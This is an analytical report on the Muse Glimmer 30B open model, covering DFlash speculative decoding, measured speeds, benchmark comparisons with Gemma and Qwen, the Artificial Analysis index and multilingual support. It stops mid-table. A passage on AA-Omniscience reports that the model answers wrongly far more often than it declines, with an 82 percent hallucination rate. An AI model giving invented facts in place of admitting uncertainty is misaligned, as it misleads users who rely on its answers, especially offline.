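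τ = 1 + *a*₁ + *a*₁*a*₂ + … + *a*₁*a*₂⋯*a*_B

The 1 stands for the token that the main model always adds. If there are 15 proposals and each *a*ᵢ is 0.8, then

τ = (1 − 0.8¹⁶) / (1 − 0.8) = 4.9

At an acceptance rate of 0.7, the average falls to 3.3 tokens. Late proposals add little, because even at a rate of 0.8 the software accepts all 15 in only 3.5 percent of passes. At that rate, three proposals would give an average of 3.0 tokens.

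*DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) calculates the average time per token by adding the drafting and checking times and dividing by τ, the average number of tokens generated per pass. If checking takes as long as an ordinary pass and drafting adds 15 percent, 4.9 tokens per pass make generation 4.2 times as fast.

### DFlash, the method behind the draft model

Older draft models, such as EAGLE-3, generate tokens one at a time, so a longer draft takes longer to produce. These models therefore have to be very small, and EAGLE-3 has only one layer. DFlash generates the whole draft in one pass. Its draft model receives the last confirmed token, called the anchor, followed by 15 blanks, and fills them all in at once. This is a form of block diffusion. Diffusion language models normally refine their text over several passes, but one rough pass is enough here because the main model checks the result.

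Muse Glimmer's draft model has five layers. *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)*, a page for an independent Mac conversion, lists its uncompressed file at 5.1 GB, which implies about 2.5 billion parameters. A model of that size would predict 15 tokens poorly from the text alone, so it also uses the main model's internal vectors. The software takes these from the main model's layers 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49, which are spread almost evenly from bottom to top. It joins the five vectors for each token, condenses them with a matrix and feeds the result into the keys and values of every layer in the draft model.

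These vectors already contain some information about what the main model will write several tokens later, and obtaining them takes no extra computation because the main model has already produced them. When Chen and colleagues trained a draft model without them, it typically made generation only two to three times as fast on mathematics problems. They also compared draft models with three, five and eight layers. On one mathematics test, these averaged 5.6, 6.0 and 6.3 tokens per pass, but the five-layer model was the fastest overall because the eight-layer model took longer to write its drafts.

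Filling in all the blanks at once can produce words that don't fit together. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the software samples each position of the draft independently. If a sentence could continue with either "on Tuesday" or "next week", the draft might combine them into "on week", and the check would reject the second word.

### Training on the main model's own text

A draft model has to predict what the main model will write, including its mistakes, so Meta trained the draft model on Muse Glimmer's own responses to prompts from the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages. Meta chose anchors at random in each response, about one for every 16 tokens, and trained the draft model to predict the tokens after each one.

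Mistakes early in a draft do the most damage because the software discards everything after them. The original DFlash method gives early positions more weight in the loss, and the weights follow a fixed curve. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *D-PACE*, argue that this wastes training effort. Once a draft model predicts the first few tokens well, the later ones start to limit the length of the accepted text. Meta used their objective, which recalculates the weights for each example:

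loss = −Σⱼ *w*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ

*w*ⱼ = the sum of *c*₁*c*₂⋯*c*ₘ for *m* = *j* to *B*

*c*ᵢ = 0.5 + 0.5*q*ᵢ

Here *q*ⱼ is the probability the draft model gives to the main model's token at position *j*, and 0.5 is the paper's default setting. The weight *w*ⱼ roughly measures how many accepted tokens depend on position *j*.

Suppose a draft has three positions and the draft model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The weights are then 2.03, 1.08 and 0.51. If training raises the second probability to 0.9, the third weight rises to 0.81, because the software will now reach the third token more often. The added 0.5 keeps a single bad guess from reducing the later weights to almost zero.

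Wu and colleagues tested the objective with three- and five-layer draft models for Qwen3-4B, where it increased the speedup by 8.0 to 9.7 percent compared with the fixed weights. They also trained a draft model to maximise the estimated number of accepted tokens directly, but it yielded barely more than one token per pass and made generation slower than using no draft model. Meta has not published a similar comparison for Muse Glimmer.

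### Measured speeds with drafting

Meta measured the 16.8 GB version together with the compressed draft model.

| Machine | Software | Without drafting | With drafting | Speedup given by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | llama.cpp | 74.9 tokens/s | 233.4 tokens/s | 3.1× |
| M4 Max | ExecuTorch | 23.7 tokens/s | 37.8 tokens/s | 1.5× |
| M5 Max | ExecuTorch | 26.6 tokens/s | 50.2 tokens/s | 1.8× |

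Dividing the Mac speeds gives 1.6 and 1.9, so Meta seems to have rounded down. The tests ran one request at a time with greedy decoding. The speeds with drafting are averages over a "diverse prompt set" that Meta doesn't describe further. ExecuTorch is PyTorch's software for running models on personal devices. Because the PC and the Macs used different programs, the table compares combinations of hardware and software.

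### Why Macs gain less

Drafting speeds up generation only if checking many tokens takes about as long as writing one. Serving eight requests at once is a similar test, because the processor also handles eight tokens each time it reads the weights. In LMSYS's measurements, a step for eight requests took only 2 percent longer than a step for one on an RTX 5090 with weights in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, but 2.3 times as long on the M5 Pro. The Mac's graphics processor has less spare arithmetic capacity, so checking a long draft lengthens each step much more.

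Results from Meta's two Macs support this explanation. The M5 Max has 12 percent more bandwidth than the M4 Max, and it is 12 percent faster without drafting but 33 percent faster when both use drafting. In the M5 generation, Apple added units for AI arithmetic to each graphics core, which help far more with checking drafts than with reading weights.

The speedup also depends on the software. When LMSYS ran the Q4_K_M version on an RTX 5090 in SGLang, drafting made generation only 1.9 times as fast, raising it from 72.6 to 140.7 tokens per second. In that setup, a step for eight requests took 2.5 times as long as a step for one, much as on the Mac. Yet Meta reached 233.4 tokens per second with the same kind of card and file in llama.cpp. SGLang's Mac version did not support drafting at launch.

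Meta may also have used shorter drafts on the Macs. ExecuTorch lets users choose the draft length, and PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026) includes a sample command for NVIDIA cards that sets it to only three tokens. The post reports a 1.5-fold speedup on an M5 Pro, from 21.6 to 33.0 tokens per second. The 21.6 figure is suspicious because the chip's bandwidth of 307 GB/s limits the 16.8 GB version to about 19 tokens per second. PyTorch may have used a smaller file or named the wrong chip.

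Mac users can also draft without a draft model. The software searches the earlier text for the last few words and proposes whatever followed them. *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)* reports speedups of 1.3 to 2.0 times with this method, using the best draft length for each task. Meta got about the same speedup from DFlash on its Macs, but this method needs no extra memory for weights. It should work best when the output repeats its input, as when an agent edits a file of code.

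### Sampling and less predictable text

Meta measured speed with greedy decoding but recommends sampling at a temperature of 1.0, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Sampling sometimes selects less likely tokens, which are harder for the draft model to predict. In Chen and colleagues' tests on small Qwen3 models, the average speedup fell from 4.9 times with greedy decoding to 4.1 times with sampling. Meta's figures are therefore probably somewhat higher than users will see at the recommended settings.

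z-lab's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-DFlash2* tests Meta's draft model under those settings, at high reasoning strength. z-lab is the group behind DFlash, and the page promotes a successor to Meta's draft model. The tests ran on an H200, a data-centre processor.

| Test | Tokens per pass | Speedup, one request | Speedup, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.43 | 3.88× | 1.37× |
| HumanEval (code) | 4.11 | 3.23× | 1.21× |
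| MBPP (code) | 3.74 | 3.08× | 1.14× |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.52 | 2.57× | 0.97× |

Open conversation is the hardest to predict and mathematics the easiest, because worked solutions repeat numbers and phrases. Hugging Face also found the draft model well suited to structured text such as code. When the processor handles 32 requests at once, it already reuses each weight many times and has little capacity left to check drafts, so drafting slightly slows conversation. *DScale* (2026) profiled a smaller model serving 16 requests and found that checking took 83.3 percent of the processor's time and drafting 10.9 percent.

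The successor, DFlash 2, started from Meta's draft model. It keeps several candidate tokens for each position and picks ones that fit together, which should prevent combinations like "on week". It raised the average to 6.57 tokens per pass on GSM8K and 4.42 on MT-Bench.

Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod who had no such stake in the results, tested the model on a DGX Spark the day it was released. Drafting raised the speed from 11.67 to 21.57 tokens per second in vLLM and from 11.16 to 23.74 in SGLang, with about two to three tokens per pass, but had no effect in llama.cpp. LMSYS had reported a threefold gain on the same kind of machine. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Morishige used early versions of vLLM and SGLang and the prompts differed.

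### Long contexts

An agent's context is often tens of thousands of tokens long, and a draft model may not have learned to handle that length. Chen and colleagues tested a draft model for Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. When the main model summarised government reports, the average fell from 4.53 tokens per pass at 1,000 tokens of context to 2.09 at 32,000. A short round of training on 1,600 long examples raised the average at 32,000 tokens to 3.56.

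This problem also affects real agents. In *three months of speed up experiments on a 3090 ti*, a developer using Qwen3.6-27B for agent work eventually replaced DFlash with another drafting method, whose speed did not drop sharply in long contexts.

Muse Glimmer's draft model may handle long contexts better. Meta lists its sequence length as 128K tokens, and all five of its layers use a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, which keeps its cache below about 40 MiB. But Meta gives no tokens-per-pass figures for long contexts. PyTorch charts speed against context length on an M5 Max and a data-centre A100, but it used a coding prompt that it acknowledges is easy to draft for. z-lab used short benchmark questions and limited responses to 4,096 tokens. It is still unclear how much drafting speeds up generation late in a long agent session.

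### NVIDIA's 20,000 tokens per second

NVIDIA introduces Muse Glimmer as a model for desktops and workstations and says it "delivers 20K tokens/sec on a single GPU". That figure comes from Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre processor, and is the total output across many simultaneous requests. For example, 400 users each receiving 50 tokens per second would add up to 20,000.

LMSYS tested the B300, a processor of that generation. A single user got 92 tokens per second without drafting and 309 with it, and eight users together got about 1,300. NVIDIA's number is useful to a company serving many people from one machine, but it doesn't indicate how fast an agent at home will respond.

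### How long a user waits

In Meta's compression tests, the 16.8 GB version averaged 10,774 tokens per response, most of them presumably reasoning. The next table shows how long a response of that length would take to generate at the measured speeds, not counting the time to read the prompt.

| Machine | Without drafting | With drafting |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 2 min 24 s | 46 s |
| M5 Max | 6 min 45 s | 3 min 35 s |
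| M4 Max | 7 min 35 s | 4 min 45 s |
| DGX Spark (Morishige, vLLM) | 15 min 23 s | 8 min 20 s |

Cloud services fall between the PC and the Macs in speed. *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists median speeds of 88 to 97 tokens per second for three providers, so the same response would take about two minutes. An RTX 5090 with drafting is more than twice as fast, at least on Meta's prompts.

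The number of tokens a model generates can affect response time more than its speed per token. Morishige gave three models the same four easy questions in Japanese, and all of them answered correctly. Gemma4-31B generated only 6.84 tokens per second but finished in 42 seconds, because it answered without reasoning first. Muse Glimmer was faster per token but took 203 seconds at high reasoning strength, or 78 seconds with drafting. One question limited the answer to 50 characters, and Muse Glimmer spent 90 seconds on it without drafting. At low reasoning strength, the same question took 36 seconds, so for simple requests a lower setting can save about as much time as the draft model.

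## Results against comparable open models

Meta claims that Muse Glimmer sets "a new standard" for its size in tool use, multi-step planning and agent tasks. The main results table in *Muse Glimmer 30B* compares the model with Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B on 24 capability measures. Muse Glimmer has the top score on 14, Qwen on eight and Gemma on two. Compared with each model separately, it beats Gemma on 21 measures and Qwen on 14, so the claim depends mostly on the comparison with Qwen.

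The table below leaves out the image, desktop and multilingual tests. Scores are out of 100, except for GDPval-AA, which uses a rating scale like the one in chess.

| Test | Tasks | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPAtlas (use of many tools) | 500 | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 900 | 74.6 | 61.7 | 71.1 | Meta |
| GAIA2 (simulated everyday apps) | 800 | 43.3 | 36.4 | 40.0 | Meta |
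| WildClawBench (long mixed tasks) | 60 | 47.6 | 37.6 | 43.2 | Meta |
| SkillsBench (tasks with written guides) | 86 | 44.3 | 32.4 | 46.6 | Meta |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | not given | 23.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 220 | 953 | 811 | 1141 | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 | Meta; Qwen's score from Alibaba |
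| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 731 | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 | Meta |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 89 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 | Artificial Analysis |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 288 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 39.8 | Artificial Analysis |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 | Meta; rivals' scores from their makers |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | Artificial Analysis |
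| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,158 | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 294 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 70.8 | Meta; Gemma's score from Google |
| BEAM-128K (memory of long conversations) | 400 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 63.0 | Meta |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 100 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 | Artificial Analysis |

These are Muse Glimmer's scores at high reasoning strength. At xhigh, it would overtake Qwen on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam but lose its lead on SciCode.

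### How large a gap has to be

Many of these gaps are too small to rank the models. On AIME, Muse Glimmer's lead over Qwen is less than a fifth of one question. A rough check uses the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different selection of tasks. For a score *p* (as a fraction) on *n* pass-or-fail tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The error in the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Researchers usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about twice this combined error.

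| Test | Muse Glimmer's lead over Qwen | Standard error of the gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPAtlas | +13.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| IFBench | +6.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| GAIA2 | +3.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| AA-LCR | +6.7 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +1.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | −9.0 | 7.4 | −1.2 |

The models faced the same tasks, but the calculation treats the tasks as different, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller than calculated. Even so, only the MCPAtlas result is clear on its own. The loss on Terminal-Bench is only eight tasks out of 89, although it looks large.

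### What the decisive tests ask

MCPAtlas gives the model access to more than 20 tool servers, including GitHub, the notes service Notion and the financial data service Twelve Data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to such services. The model has to choose the right tools, combine what they return and answer a question. An AI judge compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain, and the model passes if its score is above 0.75. The judge grades only the final answer, so clumsy tool use doesn't lower the score if the answer contains the right facts.

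DeepSearchQA asks research questions whose answers are often lists. The model gets one browsing tool, which can search the web, open a page and find text on it. The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answers that it found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a question has ten correct answers and the model lists eight, six of them correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Meta gave all three models the same search engine.

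In τ³-Banking, the model handles customer service for an online bank. It has to find rules scattered across policy guides, help pages and compliance procedures while talking to a simulated customer. Muse Glimmer scores 23.5, well ahead of both rivals, but still fails about three quarters of the cases.

WildClawBench has 60 long tasks in six categories, including office work, coding, creative work and safety. The agent can use a browser, a command line, files, email and a calendar.

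AA-LCR and BEAM-128K test how well models handle long contexts without tools. AA-LCR's questions require reasoning across several documents, such as company accounts and legal texts. BEAM-128K places a whole conversation of about 128,000 tokens in the context and tests recall of details such as the order of events or a fact that changed along the way. Muse Glimmer leads both rivals on both tests, despite its small KV cache and many local layers. But BEAM-128K's conversations are about as long as Muse Glimmer's standard window allows, while the rivals accept texts twice that length.

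Among the text tests scored out of 100, Muse Glimmer trails Qwen by the most on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the agent works at a command line on software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. It also trails Qwen by 2.3 points, or about two tasks, on SkillsBench. In that benchmark, the agent must use folders of instructions and helper scripts, called skills, to do specialised jobs, and hidden tests check the result.

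#### The gap in professional work

GDPval-AA covers 44 occupations. For each task, the model has to produce finished files within 250 turns, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis compares the work of different models in pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, with human professionals at 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, the share of comparisons that model *A* should win against model *B* is

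1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

where *R* is a model's rating. Muse Glimmer's rating is 188 points below Qwen's, so the formula predicts that its work would win about 25 percent of comparisons with Qwen's. It would win about 43 percent against the human baseline and 69 percent against Gemma. For someone who wants finished documents from a local agent, this is a serious weakness.

### A pattern in the wins and losses

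Muse Glimmer does best on tasks where an agent has to find information with well-defined tools and report it. It does worst against Qwen on tasks where the agent has to operate a whole computer or produce finished work, as in Terminal-Bench, GDPval-AA and the OSWorld desktop test. Muse Glimmer and Qwen are level on software repair, and both trail Gemma slightly on science and general knowledge.

This fits the simulated mailboxes and calendars in Muse Glimmer's training, although it also included command-line tools. The model may also have inherited part of the weakness from its teacher. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that the July version of Muse Spark had improved substantially at professional work but still lagged the leading models on GDPval-AA.

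WildClawBench fits the pattern less well, because Muse Glimmer leads on it even though it includes coding and creative work. The benchmark has only 60 tasks, so the 4.4-point lead over Qwen could be due to chance. Muse Glimmer may also have an advantage because it was trained with the software Meta used to run the test.

### Who ran each test

Sorting all 24 measures by the origin of their scores gives a less favourable picture than the total of 14.

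| Origin of the scores | Measures | Muse Glimmer has the top score on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta tested all three models | 12 | 8 |
| Meta used a rival maker's own score for at least one rival | 4 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis tested all three models | 8 | 3 |

This difference does not prove bias, because the numbers are small and the two organisations chose different kinds of tests. Half of the Artificial Analysis measures cover science, expert knowledge or college-level questions about images, where the three models score similarly, while Meta's measures include most of the tool tests.

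Still, Meta had a stake in the results and made many choices in producing them. *Muse Glimmer 30B* states that the rival models ran in thinking mode but doesn't give their sampling settings or limits on answer length. A tight limit would hurt a model that reasons at greater length because, according to Meta's model card, an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong.

Meta used some scores that Alibaba and Google published for their own models. These may favor the rivals, since both companies have every reason to publish their best results. The companies may also have used different prompts or software, so small gaps are even less meaningful.

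#### Two versions of SWE-Bench Pro

The two software-repair tests show that Muse Glimmer's standing against Qwen can depend on which Qwen score is used. On SWE-Bench Verified, Meta used Alibaba's published score for Qwen, and Muse Glimmer trails by 1.2 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, Alibaba had tested Qwen on a refined version of the benchmark, while Meta had tested Muse Glimmer on the original 731 tasks. Meta therefore retested Qwen on the original tasks, and Muse Glimmer leads by 1.0 point.

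Meta was right not to mix the two versions, because refining a benchmark usually means repairing or removing faulty tasks, which tends to raise scores. But Qwen ran in Meta's harness for one test and apparently in Alibaba's for the other, and it may do better in the harness its makers chose than in Meta's simple one. Both tests are best read as ties.

### Familiar software and AI judges

An agent's score depends partly on its harness. Meta ran both GAIA2 and WildClawBench in OpenClaw. The sample training record in Meta's report carries an OpenClaw label, so Muse Glimmer had trained on OpenClaw sessions. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench in Terminus 2 and GDPval-AA in its own harness, Stirrup, and Muse Glimmer scored lower than Qwen on both.

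Training on OpenClaw is legitimate because many users will run the model in it. The scores are a reasonable guide for those users and a weaker one for people who use other harnesses. Familiarity with OpenClaw can't explain all of the results, because Muse Glimmer also scored highest on τ³-Banking, which Artificial Analysis ran.

GAIA2 also resembles the simulated apps in Muse Glimmer's training data. Qwen and Gemma may have been trained less on such apps, so part of Muse Glimmer's 3.3-point lead over Qwen could come from familiarity with the format.

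Meta's own results also show that GAIA2 scores depend strongly on the setup. To get a baseline for a multilingual version of the test, Meta scored the models on English tasks from four of GAIA2's five categories, leaving out the one about time.

| Setup | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2, five categories | 43.3 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| English baseline, four categories | 73.7 | 43.2 | 56.6 |

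Muse Glimmer's lead over Qwen is 3 points in one setup and 17 in the other. The missing category can't account for this difference. If all five categories count equally, a model that averages 73.7 on four of them would score about 59 overall even with zero on the fifth. The harness, the grading or the tasks must therefore differ between the setups in a way that affects Muse Glimmer more than its rivals. Meta does not explain the discrepancy, and neither figure reliably measures the model's lead.

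#### Grading by other models

Meta used AI judges, alone or with fixed checks, for five of the text tests in the first table: MCPAtlas, DeepSearchQA, GAIA2, WildClawBench and BEAM-128K. Muse Glimmer came first on all five. It came first on three of the five text tests that Meta ran with only fixed checks, such as hidden software tests or exact answers.

The judges were models from Google and OpenAI, so they had no obvious reason to favour Meta. But a judge can make more mistakes with one model's style of answer than with another's. On GAIA2, each model fails roughly 60 percent of the tasks. If the judge wrongly accepted 5 percent more of one model's failures than of another's, the first model would gain

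0.60 × 5 = 3 points

which is almost the whole gap between Muse Glimmer and Qwen. On MCPAtlas, the same kind of error would have to be far larger to erase a lead of 13 points. A sample of answers marked by people would show how reliable the judges were, but Meta's report includes none.

### Independent results at launch

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Meta gave the company early access to Muse Glimmer, and the company published its results on release day in *Muse Glimmer: Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026).

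| Model | Intelligence Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36 |
| Muse Glimmer | 35 |
| Gemma4-31B | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 |

Muse Glimmer almost matched Kimi K2.5, an open model with 33 times as many parameters, and scored 21 points higher than Meta's previous open model. It scored three points lower than Qwen3.6-27B, a slightly smaller model that was already almost four months old (Willison wrote about its release on 22 April).

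The company also reported a weakness that does not appear in Meta's table. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model doesn't get right, so a model can lower it by declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. Muse Glimmer's rate was 82 percent, compared with 49 percent for Qwen, and Gemma's was higher still. Muse Glimmer answered about as many questions correctly as its peers, but when it didn't produce a correct answer, it was much more likely than Qwen to give a wrong one than to decline.

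An agent that can look up facts needs its memory less, which may be why this weakness didn't prevent a good score on DeepSearchQA. The weakness matters more when the model works offline, where an invented fact may go unnoticed.

#### Hands-on comparisons

Individual trials are fewer and less controlled. In Pedal Assist Coding's *Not Much of a Glimmer* (2026), a software developer gave Muse Glimmer a documentation-review task that Qwen 3.6 had already done. Running on a Mac Studio with 64 GB of memory, Muse Glimmer took more than twice as long and found only a small part of what Qwen had found.

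The time comparison may be unfair because the developer ran Muse Glimmer with 8-bit weights but normally uses 4-bit ones on that machine. If Qwen's weights were 4-bit, the computer had to read about twice as much data per token for Muse Glimmer, although the draft model should have offset some of this. The poorer review is harder to explain by the 8-bit weights, which should be at least as accurate as 4-bit ones. This was only one task with one prompt, but the result is consistent with the one on GDPval-AA, where the model also had to produce finished work.

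Qwen3.6-27B had longer-term users by then. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Georgi Gerganov of ggml-org, the group behind llama.cpp, said he had used it almost daily for a month and a half. He called it "a very capable local model for coding tasks", mainly small and mundane ones. On release day, Willison found that Muse Glimmer could explore a code project, but he didn't give a rival model the same task. Raschka withheld judgement the day after the release and expected a few days of use to show where the model really ranked.

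### The distance to larger models

Muse Glimmer scored 35 on the August index, which also puts it behind its teacher, Muse Spark. The first version of Muse Spark, from April, scored 43 in July. The eight-point gap is approximate because an update to the grading had raised scores slightly in the meantime, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 6 August. Muse Spark 1.2, the current version when Muse Glimmer came out, was 22 points ahead of it.

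Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index that week with 63 points, 28 more than Muse Glimmer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a redesigned index in late October. Muse Glimmer trails the leading models by a wide margin across a broad set of tests, so its near tie with its teacher on DeepSearchQA is an exception. Web research suits the small model unusually well.

### The index after September

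Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times since the launch. The first revision, version 4.2, came out on 4 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It removed GPQA Diamond because the best models were scoring close to the maximum, and it added two harder tests of professional work. It also doubled the weight of private test material to 40 percent, so that developers could not tune their models to the questions.

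In the revision, the company also corrected two tests on which Muse Glimmer had led. It fixed errors and ambiguities in the AA-LCR answer keys and changed the SciCode grading software so that slow but correct programs no longer counted as failures. Meta acknowledges in its October report that it still uses the earlier scores. The corrections could have moved any of the three models up or down. Muse Glimmer and Gemma were 0.2 points apart on SciCode, so even a small change could reverse their order.

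In the next version of its index, 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows across business software, and moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0. Version 5 followed on 27 October. The current index includes tests of professional work, command-line tasks and factual reliability, but none of the three Artificial Analysis tests on which Muse Glimmer had led.

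#### Why the score fell to 6

Artificial Analysis gives Muse Glimmer a score of 6 on its current index, compared with a median of 12 for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. This index is much harder than the previous one and uses a different scale, so a lower score than before does not mean the model has become worse.

The index is a weighted average of its parts. The largest group of professional tasks, AA-Briefcase, contributes up to 15 points. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the company converts a model's Elo rating *R* on these tasks into

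15 × (*R* − 500) / 2,000

points, with a minimum of zero. A model rated 1,000, the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort, gets only 3.75 of the 15.

Guessing also loses a model points on this index. Five points depend on the hallucination rate, and a model receives 5 × (1 − rate). With the rates measured in August, Muse Glimmer would earn 0.9 points and Qwen3.6-27B about 2.6. The current version of the test may give different rates, but a 1.7-point gap is large when the whole score is 6.

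### Newer models of the same size

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August, four days after Muse Glimmer. It has as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B and, like Muse Glimmer, an Apache 2.0 licence. It scored 52 on the index then in use (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). That was 17 points more than Muse Glimmer had scored a week earlier and one point less than an open model with 753 billion parameters.

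The lead has survived the change of index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists the model at four levels of effort.

| Model and setting | Current index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, xhigh | 20 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 10 | 13.3 |
| Muse Glimmer, high | 6 | 4.8 |

Qwen3.8 scores higher without reasoning than Muse Glimmer does with it. Muse Glimmer is faster, finishing a task in about a third of the time Qwen3.8 needs without reasoning and a sixth of the time it needs at its highest setting. The average task costs $0.21 with Muse Glimmer and $3.53 with Qwen3.8 at xhigh.

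These times and prices come from cloud services, so they don't carry over directly to a home computer. Token counts are a better guide there, because dense models of similar size generate tokens at similar speeds on the same machine. Over the whole index, Qwen3.8 at xhigh generated 128 million tokens and Muse Glimmer generated 39.5 million, so Qwen3.8 would take a little more than three times as long, ignoring any difference in draft models.

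Users have noticed the delay. Willison titled his review *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026). The developer at Pedal Assist Coding also got good results from Qwen3.8 on the same Mac Studio, but some work took 15 to 20 times as long as it would have with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For an agent that books meetings while its user waits, a faster but less capable model could be the better choice. The current index has no test quite like MCPAtlas, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3.8 also leads in the kind of tool use where Muse Glimmer is strongest.

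Other developers have entered the same size class. In *August 2026.3*, the newsletter writer nezhar argues that about 30 billion parameters is becoming the default size for open models and names NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as another August release. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from the company Thinking Machines, a score of 20. It highlighted the score because the model uses few parameters per token, but such a model doesn't necessarily fit into the same memory as Muse Glimmer.

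Meta's technical report came out on 26 October, more than ten weeks after Qwen3.8 27B, but compares Muse Glimmer only with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B. Against those two, the claim of a new standard is well supported for tool use on MCPAtlas but doubtful for agent work in general. When the report came out, a different model already led the independent index among open models of this size.

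## Support for more than 100 languages

Meta claims that Muse Glimmer's training data covered more than 100 languages, that the model supports 137 "language varieties", and that its agent skills carry over from English to other languages. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

Outsiders can't check the claim about training data because Meta hasn't published a list of the training languages or the amount of text in each. NVIDIA repeats the claim on its page for the model but hasn't published these details either. The list in *Muse Glimmer 30B* covers only supported languages, and Meta based it on how well the model translates.

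### How Meta defined support

The team had the model translate into and out of English and scored the results with chrF++, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The 88 language varieties that scored at least 50, including German, Swahili and Tamil, are classed as having "strong" support. Another 49 scored 40 to 49 and are classed as "usable", including Hausa, Khmer and Egyptian Arabic.

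Some languages appear on the list in more than one variety. Portuguese has European and Brazilian entries, Hindi has one entry in its own script and one in Latin letters, and Arabic has six entries. Merging such entries leaves about 125 languages.

In its usual form, chrF++ compares sequences of one to six characters and of one or two words. For each length, precision is the share of the model's sequences that also occur in the human translation, and recall is the share of the human translation's sequences that the model produced. Averaging over the eight lengths gives *P* and *R*, and the score is

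100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

which gives recall more weight than precision.

Comparing characters gives partial credit for words that are nearly right. Suppose the human translator wrote the German word "Besprechungen" (meetings) and the model wrote "Besprechung" (meeting). The words don't match, but all ten pairs of neighbouring letters in the model's word also occur in the translator's.

### Why Chinese, Japanese and Korean are missing

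Chinese, Japanese and Korean are in neither tier. The model scores above 56 when translating from them into English, but only 33.9, 34.9 and 36.5 when translating from English into them. The two directions average about 45, which would be enough for the usable tier, so Meta apparently required a passing score in each direction.

The team attributes the low scores partly to chrF++. Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so the software treats a long stretch of text as a single word, which almost never matches exactly. Each character also carries more meaning than a letter. Chinese has two everyday words for Tuesday, 星期二 and 周二. If the translator used one and the model used the other, both would be correct, but the two words share only one character and no pair of characters. Korean has spaces, but each character represents a whole syllable.

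The dense characters probably matter more than the missing spaces. Thai, Lao and Khmer are also written without spaces between words, but they use separate letters for sounds, and all three are on the list. Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B also fall below the threshold in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Muse Glimmer reaches 81.5 in all three languages on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which is in line with strong-tier languages, so their absence from the list is a poor indication of how well the model handles them.

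The tiers can be misleading in other cases too. Serbian is rated only "usable", while Croatian and Bosnian are rated "strong", even though speakers of all three can understand one another. One possible reason is that the tests require Serbian in Cyrillic, so a correct translation in Latin letters would score almost zero.

### Translation, reading and knowledge

Meta used three translation tests. WMT24++ contains news, literature, social media posts and speech. FLORES+ contains sentences from Wikimedia articles. BOUQuET covers the most language varieties, and its original texts were written in nine languages other than English, partly to keep the texts out of training data.

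| Test and direction | Varieties | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
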